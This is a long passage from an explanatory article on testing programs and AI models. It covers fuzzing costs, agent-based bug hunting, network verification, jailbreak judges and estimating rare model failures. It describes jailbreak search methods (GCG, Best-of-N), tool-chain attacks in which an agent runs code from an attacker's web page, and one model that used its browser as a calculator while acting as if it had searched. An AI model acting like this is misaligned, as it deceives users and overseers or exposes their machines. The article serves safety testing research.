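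The law is empirical, and some programs depart from it. For three of the six programs that the researchers fuzzed longest, multiplying the machines did not steadily increase the number of inputs worth keeping. In the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight. In libxml2, coverage rose unexpectedly after a slow stretch, so flat coverage doesn't always mean that the fuzzer has nothing left to find.

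Böhme and Falk apply the law to an attacker. Suppose Google uses a hundred times its usual number of machines for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need a hundred times as many machines as Google used that month to find another five. By the same law, an attacker with twice as many machines as Google would find 0.75 new bugs on average, so the paper's 15% chance of success for this case looks too low. The law favors defenders only while attackers use the same kind of search, because an agent may easily find a bug that a fuzzer would very rarely hit.

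### Estimating the price of the next discovery

Böhme uses the Good–Turing estimate for the chance that the next input shows something new, which also lets a tester see how quickly returns are falling. The estimate is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that appeared in exactly one of the *n* runs so far. If about *f*₁ of those *n* runs showed a behaviour that no other run did, the next run should have a similar chance of showing a new one.

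Twelve hours into Böhme's test on the image library, the estimated rate of discovery was one new path every 142,000 inputs, or every 89 seconds. By the end of the first day, the wait for a new path had grown to about 13 minutes.

The same arithmetic works for agents. Suppose 200 runs at $20 each report 60 different bugs, 30 of which appear in only one run (all invented numbers). The average cost so far is $67 per bug. The next run should report about 30/200 = 0.15 new bugs, so the next new bug should cost about $133. A tester who changes the model or moves to other files has to restart the count, because the old runs no longer represent the new ones.

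### Agents also search by repetition

The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this price "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole campaign took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, or about $20 per run.

The figure of $20,000 is a rough estimate of what such a bug costs. One success in a thousand runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the average cost per bug could be between $3,600 and $790,000. The campaign also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost per finding was about $500. The FFmpeg campaign took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

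AFuzz, which looks for new bugs in V8 that resemble old ones, shows the trade-off between price and chance of success more directly. Park and Yun gave several versions of it a budget of about $1,000 each. Some versions split the work among four agents, and others used one. The effort setting controlled how much the model reasoned.

| Version | Past bugs examined | Cost per past bug | New bugs found | Cost per new bug |
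|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, high effort | 39 | $25.30 | 3 | $329 |
| One agent, high effort | 82 | $12.10 | 8 | $124 |
| Four agents, low effort | 127 | $7.80 | 4 | $249 |
| One agent, low effort | 300 | $3.30 | 2 | $499 |

The version that cost the least per try cost the most per bug found. But the counts are small, and if the two high-effort versions were equally good, a gap as large as eight to three would occur more than a fifth of the time.

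Park and Yun ran out of money after working through about 750 of the 3,146 past bugs on their list. Finishing the list at the high-effort prices would cost very roughly $30,000 to $70,000. They earned a total of $35,000 from four bug bounties.

### Published prices

Team Atlanta reports costs for Gondar, its system that combines agents with the fuzzer Jazzer, on the same 54 Java vulnerabilities. The cost of the small Jazzer run below is an estimate that assumes the same price per core-hour as the large run.

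| Search | Total cost | Vulnerabilities exploited | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, small run | about $98 | 8 | $12 |
| Jazzer, large run | $3,264 | 8 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | $182 | 27 | $7 |
| Gondar with GLM-5, an open-weight model | $392 | 35 | $11 |
| Gondar with one of three flagship models | $2,400–$3,100 | 37–41 | $66–$74 |

The large Jazzer run cost about $3,200 more than the small one and exploited no additional vulnerabilities, which makes it a real case of *p* being close to zero. Jazzer never reached the dangerous call in 46% of the vulnerabilities, and in another 39% it reached the call but could not trigger the failure.

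The last few vulnerabilities also cost more than average to find. Switching from GPT-5-nano to GLM-5 found eight more vulnerabilities for $210, or $26 each. Switching from GLM-5 to the best flagship model found another six at about $400 each.

OpenAI ran the largest campaign with a published price. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that validated 948 vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them. Each could give someone with an ordinary account more control over the machine than they should have. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of $1,213,430 in API charges, about $1,280 per vulnerability. OpenAI's agents also built a working exploit for each one, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI's price therefore covers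 much more work per bug than Gondar's, on a harder target.

De Wachter and colleagues tried to make the search very cheap. Simple programs picked out suspicious functions in more than 4,000 projects, and a small model running on three desktop machines ranked them. Stronger agents and people then checked the functions near the top and confirmed 187 memory-safety bugs. The small model could barely distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version. But on a sample of known vulnerabilities, its ranking put the faulty function among a project's top 25 candidates 1.4 times as often as a random order did. If that held for new bugs, the ranking would cut the checking needed per bug by almost 30%. The researchers did not evaluate the checking stage, so the low cost applies only to the search.

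Prices for agents go out of date within months. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, which sells security testing, reports a test on one critical V8 bug. The previous best model spent 25 hours and $350 without finding the bug, and a newer one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. That $4.24 covers one successful run on a target known to contain a bug, so it shouldn't be compared with the cost of a whole campaign like the one on OpenBSD.

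Fuzzilli and Big Sleep both ran on V8 for six months at Google Project Zero, which looks like the best opportunity for a fair cost comparison, but Groß declined to make one. A comparison would partly measure how much engineering each system had received, because Google has put some work into making its fuzzing infrastructure efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and it has not tuned either system for a low cost per bug.

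### Triage and repair

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into a one-time set-up cost *C*, a cost *X* for each run, and a cost *Y* for managing each bug. With *N* runs and *B* bugs, the total is roughly *C* + *NX* + *BY*. Not fuzzing also costs money, mostly for patching vulnerabilities that fuzzing could have prevented.

Duplicates and false alarms raise the cost of managing bugs because somebody has to sort through them. If every vulnerability report on V8 took an engineer an hour at $100 (an invented rate), sorting would add $480 to each actionable vulnerability from Fuzzilli and $210 to each from Big Sleep, which files fewer reports per actionable one. The real gap is probably smaller, since the tracker closes some of Fuzzilli's duplicates automatically. Still, at such rates sorting could easily cost more than the search.

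Anthropic pays outside security professionals to check reports by hand before it sends them to maintainers. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Carlini and colleagues expected that they might eventually have to relax the manual checks.

Park and Yun see human verification as the bottleneck for defenders, while attackers can automate more of their search. Agents can reduce this work by explaining what they find. When AFuzz reported a bug that V8's own fuzzers had found a day earlier, a V8 developer still thanked the researchers, because the fuzzers had given no explanation. Agents can also write patches, but people still have to review them. OpenAI's figure of $1,280 per vulnerability includes a patch but not the maintainers' time.

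## What carries over from software to AI models

Fuzzers, solvers and code-reading agents all work on programs that somebody wrote line by line. For a neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models, developers write a fairly short program that does arithmetic on long lists of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. The smallest version of Llama-2, a language model from 2023, has 7 billion weights.

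### A network as something to test

Someone reading the toy parser's code can see that its counter has 16 bits and ask what happens at entry 65,536. A network has no comparable line of code to read, because whatever rules it follows are spread over many weights, none of which has a name or comment explaining what it is for.

A language model also usually picks each piece of its answer at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one try and a bad one on another. If a prompt leads to a bad answer 1% of the time, ten tries will miss the problem about 90% of the time. A tester needs 299 good answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Some of the software bugs OSS-Fuzz found weren't perfectly repeatable either, but most files that crash a program do so every time.

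Failures are often a matter of degree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well automated judges rate harmful answers, uses a five-point scale from explicit refusal to full compliance. It counts answers at level 3 (partial compliance) or above as harmful. Raising that threshold to level 4 would lower every reported failure rate without any change in the models.

Repairs to AI models are also less contained than repairs to software. Adding an ownership check to the parser leaves its other functions alone, while retraining a network to remove one failure changes weights that it also uses for other things. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, illustrate the trade-off with figures for two image classifiers of the same design, trained to withstand different amounts of tampering with an image's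 colour values. The network trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the colour range recognised 84% of ordinary images, compared with 57% for the one trained for changes of up to 8/255.

Networks are in one respect easier to search than programs, because most networks compute differentiable functions. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early system for testing networks, relies on this property. It means that anyone with the weights can calculate a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input value increases. Suppose an image has 3,072 colour values and the gradient's entries have an average size of 0.1 (an invented number). Changing each value by 1/255 in whichever direction raises the output increases it by about 3,072 × 0.1 / 255 = 1.2, although each value contributes only about 0.0004.

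The toy parser gives no such guidance when it compares its tag as one number, because every wrong tag gives the same result. Gradients are less informative for text because it consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words). They can only suggest which replacements to try.

### Neuron coverage

Ordinary code coverage reveals little about a network, because much the same arithmetic runs for every input. DeepXplore therefore introduced neuron coverage. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from other units and outputs a result, and a test covers it by pushing that output above a chosen threshold. The coverage of a set of tests is then

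(neurons that at least one test covers) / (all neurons)

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and uses gradients to find inputs that make them disagree and that activate neurons earlier inputs did not. As in differential testing of programs, a disagreement is treated as a sign of an error. On average, these inputs reached 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3%.

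*TensorFuzz* (2018) applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. It also describes finer coverage measures than DeepXplore's. One divides the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

Coverage helps a fuzzer only if inputs that add coverage are more likely to reveal failures. In 2020, Harel-Canada and others questioned, based on experiments, whether this is true of neuron coverage. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reports the objection that increasing neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal when generating tests. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported the finding stated in its title.

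Most of this work used image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two copies of each with similar small changes. The model still classified one copy correctly but misclassified the other. If coverage tracks failures, the misclassified copies should add clearly more coverage than the correctly classified ones.

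Adding harmful copies of the texts raised coverage hardly more than adding harmless ones. One measure counts the neurons whose output goes outside the range seen in training. In models of Llama-2's type, it rose by 0.216 when Ren and colleagues added the harmless copies and by 0.221 when they added the harmful ones. Across all measures and models, the average difference was about 0.3%. Many of the differences were statistically reliable, but they are too small to help a tester. Some measures had also reached their maximum before any copies were added. At a low threshold, for example, the original texts already covered every neuron in BERT.

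Neuron coverage did better as a measure of variety, rising with the spread of the tests in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30. But using it to guide the generation of new tests produced only 3% to 5% more inputs that caused errors. The models were small and the errors were mostly misclassifications, so a better measure might still work for the failures of a current chatbot. For now, a tester can infer from high neuron coverage that the tests are varied, but can infer very little about how many failures remain.

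### Proving things about a network

Many networks contain neurons that output their input or zero, whichever is larger. Each of these neurons acts as a branch, so 300 of them give up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, which again causes path explosion in symbolic execution. Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it mainly on networks of this size designed to help aircraft avoid collisions.

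*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a verifier's general task as showing that, for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output Φ(*x*) of a network Φ lies outside a set *S* of unsafe outputs. Katz and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Most verifiers for large networks therefore sometimes reach no verdict.

The best current tools calculate bounds on the output and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1 and outputs max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and a tester wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds show only that the sum is at most 2. The tool can then split the range of *x* at zero. In each half, one term is always zero, so the sum is at most 1.

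Ladner and colleagues compared 13 such tools in July 2026. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Task | Weights and other parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | about 4,000 | 30 |
| Detecting aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying images from 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

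The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 and found counterexamples for 1,182. Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample, though the winner did so only once.

The properties being verified are narrow, typically that a particular image keeps its label if no colour value changes by more than a small amount. Others require an output to stay within a range, or never to fall when a certain input rises. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, so its size makes verification look more scalable than it is.

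The networks in the third row of the table are the most relevant to language models because they are also transformers. To keep the problem manageable, the benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and three attention heads, the parts that relate pieces of the input to each other. These networks classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

Language models also have too many possible inputs to test one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers proving a property for all texts up to a given length. A verifier with access only to the model's inputs and outputs may have to test every text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs structured enough to analyse without listing each one, such as all texts that fit a formal pattern.

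Even a much faster verifier would need a precise definition of the set *S* of unsafe outputs. A tester can write one for "the label changes", but nobody has a formula for "the answer helps somebody commit fraud". Fault C posed the same problem for proofs about the toy parser.

### What could replace source code

A code-reasoning agent compares what a program should do with what its code does. For AI models, several developers publish behaviour specifications that partly describe how their models should act. A tester can turn a sentence from a specification into test cases, much as the agent of Maaz and colleagues turned Python documentation into properties.

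Telling the model which rule was broken helped a great deal in Anthropic's test on logic bugs, but there the model could also look for the place where the code broke it. A behaviour specification gives the rules the developer wants the trained network to follow, but doesn't show which inputs will make the network break them.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might eventually fill this gap. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) cites work that traced refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activity. A tester could use a result like that to examine the mechanism behind a failure as well as the model's answer. But that result covers only one behaviour, whereas source code describes everything a program does.

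An explanation of how a model handled one input may fail for a slightly different one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification to check whether such explanations hold for all inputs within a small distance of the original. It does this for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In one set of experiments it certified 480 queries, all from five samples of text. This is progress on a language model, but it is still far from understanding a whole network the way a programmer can understand a parser by reading its code.

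### How often judges are wrong

No formula defines a bad answer, so testers rely on a judge, which is a model or rule that classifies answers as failures or not. Most published measurements concern jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test goals, classified by the judge as successful attacks.

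The simplest judges look for a refusal phrase at the start of the answer and count everything else as a successful attack. Davis and colleagues describe a model that was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat detergent and wrote a warning to parents instead. The rule wrongly recorded a success because the warning didn't begin with a standard refusal.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six jailbreak judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other, and wrongly flagged 6% and 4% of the harmless answers.

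JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set. That figure is high partly because only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes. Mu's percentages imply that the judge flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled, so the judge would have reported a success rate of 26% instead of the true 22%.

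They cancel much less when failures are rare. If *t* is the true success rate, *r* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

reported rate = *t*·*r* + (1 − *t*)·*f*

In this case *r* is about 75% and *f* about 12%. If *t* were only 1%, the same judge would report about 12%. In ordinary use *f* should be lower, because Mu's second set contains no refusals, which are usually easy to judge, but false alarms still distort the results most for the models that fail least.

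Repeated attempts make a false success more likely, because many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produced. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, independently each time, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless answers. A fuzzer can run billions of inputs because its sanitizer, unlike a judge, almost never raises a false alarm.

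*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which are the ones that matter most here. People labelled 6,642 of them, and four other judges then rated samples in which half the answers were harmful. Their average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't contradict Mu's figures, because selecting only flagged answers had removed most of the easy refusals. Combining the judges' ratings helped little, since the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong rating. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

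The choice of judge can therefore decide which attack or model looks worse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded against Claude Haiku in 24% of cases and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 40%. When a ChatGPT model judged instead, the figures were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look more vulnerable than Sonnet.

Davis and colleagues found an even larger difference with three small models as judges. All three were asked whether the answer complied with the request, yet the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge. Each judge also influenced the attack as it ran, so the gap reflects different searches as well as different verdicts.

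Their alternative hides the request from the judge at first. A model sees only the answer and infers what request it would satisfy. A second step compares this reconstruction with several decoys, and the answer counts as a success only if the reconstruction matches the original request in most comparisons. This reduced the range for the same attack to between 36% and 48%, and almost eliminated false alarms on refusals. But the method misses many real failures. Its average error on answers that substantively complied was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore better suited to avoiding exaggerated claims about an attack than to showing that a model is safe.

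### Agents are partly ordinary software

Ordinary software can detect some failures of AI systems, so these failures don't need a judge. An AI agent consists of a language model and tools, which are programs that search the web, write files or run code. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for vulnerabilities in how these tools work together. In its main example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent finds a patch online, downloads it, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense, but together they let whoever controls the web page run code on the user's machine.

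ChainFuzzer combines several methods from software testing. It searches the tools' code for dangerous operations that outside data could influence, then works backwards to find sequences of tools that could deliver such data to them. A language model writes a request meant to make the agent follow one of these sequences, compares the agent's log with the plan, and revises the request. Finally, a fuzzer varies the data. The oracle checks what the tool did, for example whether the test data reached a database command, so it doesn't need to interpret the agent's answer.

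Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to test 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these (83%) required more than one tool. When they removed the step that connects tools into sequences, ChainFuzzer found only 63. Outside content, such as a web page, could trigger 140 of the vulnerabilities without any mistake by the user. The count relies on ChainFuzzer's own checks, and the applications' maintainers might not consider every case a vulnerability.

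The language model still makes these systems harder to test than ordinary programs. In a sample of 200 sequences, the first version of a request led the agent through the intended steps in 27% of runs, compared with 95% after revision. Without those revisions, ChainFuzzer found 96 vulnerabilities instead of 365. These systems may be easier to repair than the model itself, though, because a developer can change a tool so that it won't run downloaded files without changing the model's weights.

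## Gradient and random search for AI model failures

A fuzzer does better than blind guessing because it gets feedback, usually code coverage. Neuron coverage is a poor guide to a language model's failures, but a tester can directly measure how close the model comes to a particular bad answer. The tester chooses a target behaviour, scores each candidate input by how likely it makes that behaviour, and changes the best candidates to get new ones. As with fuzzing, the tester doesn't need to understand why an input works.

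### Feedback and access

The available score depends on the tester's access to the model.

| Search | Feedback | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | an estimate of which changes would make the target answer more likely | the weights |
| Random changes | whether a change made the target answer more likely | the probabilities of the model's outputs |
| Repeated sampling | whether a judge flags the answer | only the answers |

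A model's output probabilities can reveal progress before its answers change. Suppose a change to the input raises the probability of a forbidden answer from one in a billion to one in a million. A hundred tries would almost certainly still produce only refusals, but the higher probability would show that the change helped. Comparing the toy parser's tag one letter at a time gave the fuzzer the same kind of feedback on partial progress.

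In 2023, Zou and others introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for text that makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. In 2024, Hughes and others studied Best-of-N, which attempts each test goal many times. They found that the share of goals achieved at least once grows predictably with the number of attempts.

Recent models resist most such attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful goals, counting a failure only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the remaining failures came from adaptive attacks, which use earlier results to choose the next attempt. Newer versions weren't always more robust. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports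 that red-teaming before a model's release regularly misses failures.

Repeating the same request can also find many failures, at least in smaller models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 undisguised harmful requests. They first had each model answer by always choosing its most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

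| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most likely tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could be judge error, since even rare false alarms add up over 10,000 answers.

### One in a million

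Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million queries on average. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent queries is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

If a model fails on one in a million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of finding a failure. If users then send a billion queries, the developer should expect about 1,000 failures. A tester would need about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure before release.

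If 10,000 queries produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That rate would still allow about 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

The average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across queries. The same average could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, or that one query in a million gets a bad answer every time. Asking the same ordinary question a million times could reveal the first kind of failure, but not the second, which needs an unusual question.

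### Searching the inputs or modelling the network

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. They had each model always choose its most likely next token, so that only the input was random. The quantity to estimate was

P(*M*(*x*) = *t*), with *x* drawn from *D*

Here *D* is a specified distribution of inputs, *M*(*x*) is the token the model chooses after input *x*, and *t* is a target token that stands in for a dangerous output.

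The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. Running 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs of each kind gave reference probabilities. The experiments tested each method on up to 256 target tokens per kind of input, with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, and allowed it roughly 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. In that many runs, random sampling has a 48% chance of producing the most common of these tokens at least once, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance for the rarest.

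Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target. They use importance sampling, which draws promising inputs more often than *D* would and then corrects for this. If *D* gives an input probability *p*(*x*) and the search gives it *q*(*x*), each hit counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the average over all draws estimates the true probability. Suppose the search draws every triggering input 10,000 times as often as *D* does, and 100 of its 10,000 draws hit the target. Each hit counts as 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. One method adjusts each position in the text separately, and the other takes a random walk through the inputs, using ideas from GCG to choose its steps.

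The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't have to find a triggering input at all. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records its activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the output. It splits each record into two parts, *a* and *b*, and combines every *a* with every *b*. From *n* runs, this gives *n*² artificial records, and the estimate is

(number of pairs *i*, *j* for which *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ produces *t*) / *n*²

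Suppose a failure requires two events that each happen once in a thousand runs. In ten thousand runs, each would happen about ten times, but the two would probably never happen together. Multiplying their rates gives an estimated joint rate of one in a million, which can be badly wrong if the events aren't independent.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average losses:

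| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Fitting a bell curve to the target's scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Input search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Input search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of input search beat QLD on all three models. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester in practice wouldn't know. They did this because many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss used to score them infinite.

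In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. Input search often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. They added a method that also works on activations and divides a rare event into more common steps, just as a one-in-a-million event can be divided into six successive one-in-ten steps. This method did best on two of the models and tied with QLD on the other when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. QLD did better when underestimates counted much more, because it mostly overestimated. The best method therefore depends on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The reference values are also noisy for the rarest tokens, since an output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about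 four times in 4.3 billion runs.

In some cases no input search can work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the hashes as random gives a good estimate of the probability that the model outputs the chosen one.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. They conjecture that analysing a network's mechanism can always match sampling, given a record of how training produced the weights. So far, the method works well only on networks with random weights, not on trained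 language models.

### Rare answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular request. The randomness therefore came from the model's choices, not from the inputs as in Wu and Hilton's work. They also used importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model that they had altered to misbehave more often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. The comparison can't confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities, because the ordinary estimates used only 10,000 answers.

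A language model then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings weren't meant to make the requests more effective, but some changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording reveals little about the others. The method also requires the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason before replying. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tests twelve models, including two frontier models, but it estimates how often they use excessive resources, not how often they give harmful answers.

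### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may want to know how bad the worst of a million queries will be after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their forecast on each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one answer to it shows the target behaviour. This provides information even if no test answer has shown the behaviour yet. They forecast three quantities:

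- the highest *p* among *n* queries;
- the share of queries whose *p* exceeds a threshold;
- the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The method converts each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, extreme value theory suggests that for the highest scores

ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

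Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set *S* to 1/*n* to find the score that one query in *n* should exceed, *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert that score back into a probability.

The exponent of *p* therefore shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so one query in 10,000 should reach about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

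To test this, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with what happened on at least 10,000 other queries. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

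| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest *p* among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest *p* were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been off by thousands. The method underestimated the highest *p* in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Most of the tests used the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the average error was 0.17.

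The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries and include the kinds that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the second assumption can fail. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test with a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. Fitting a line to the scores of ordinary prompts gives no information about these rare ones.

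They break the forecast error down roughly as

forecast − actual = *T* + *C* − *G*

*T* is noise from having only a few high scores, *C* is the error from assuming a straight line where there is a curve, and *G* is the underestimate that results when the test lacks a dangerous kind of input. For real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, the method was used to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

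Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

### Failures that need a situation

A user might tell an assistant that a colleague has left the company, then a few messages later ask it to send the invoices to the whole team. The last request looks harmless, but sending the invoices to the former colleague would be a failure. Randomly changing the words of that request won't produce the earlier message. If a failure needs three suitable messages, and random changes produce each with a probability of one in a thousand, all three will occur together once in a billion attempts on average,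 unless the search's score rises with each suitable message it finds.

Sampling can cover realistic situations if a person or another model writes them. Jones and colleagues had a language model write about 100,000 descriptions of an assistant's job and manner, then tested whether a model in each role would choose options such as gaining power. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it chooses its own actions in a longer task.

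The tester also has to specify the target behaviour before searching. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A search for harmful answers would not have targeted this behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an audit of ordinary conversations would have caught it before release. In such an audit, the new model writes the next reply in real conversations that users had with an older model, and other models check the replies for misbehaviour.

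### What odd-looking inputs show

Gradient and random search often produce text that no ordinary user would type. Jones and colleagues argue that optimisation can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because it searches in the wrong place or stops too early.

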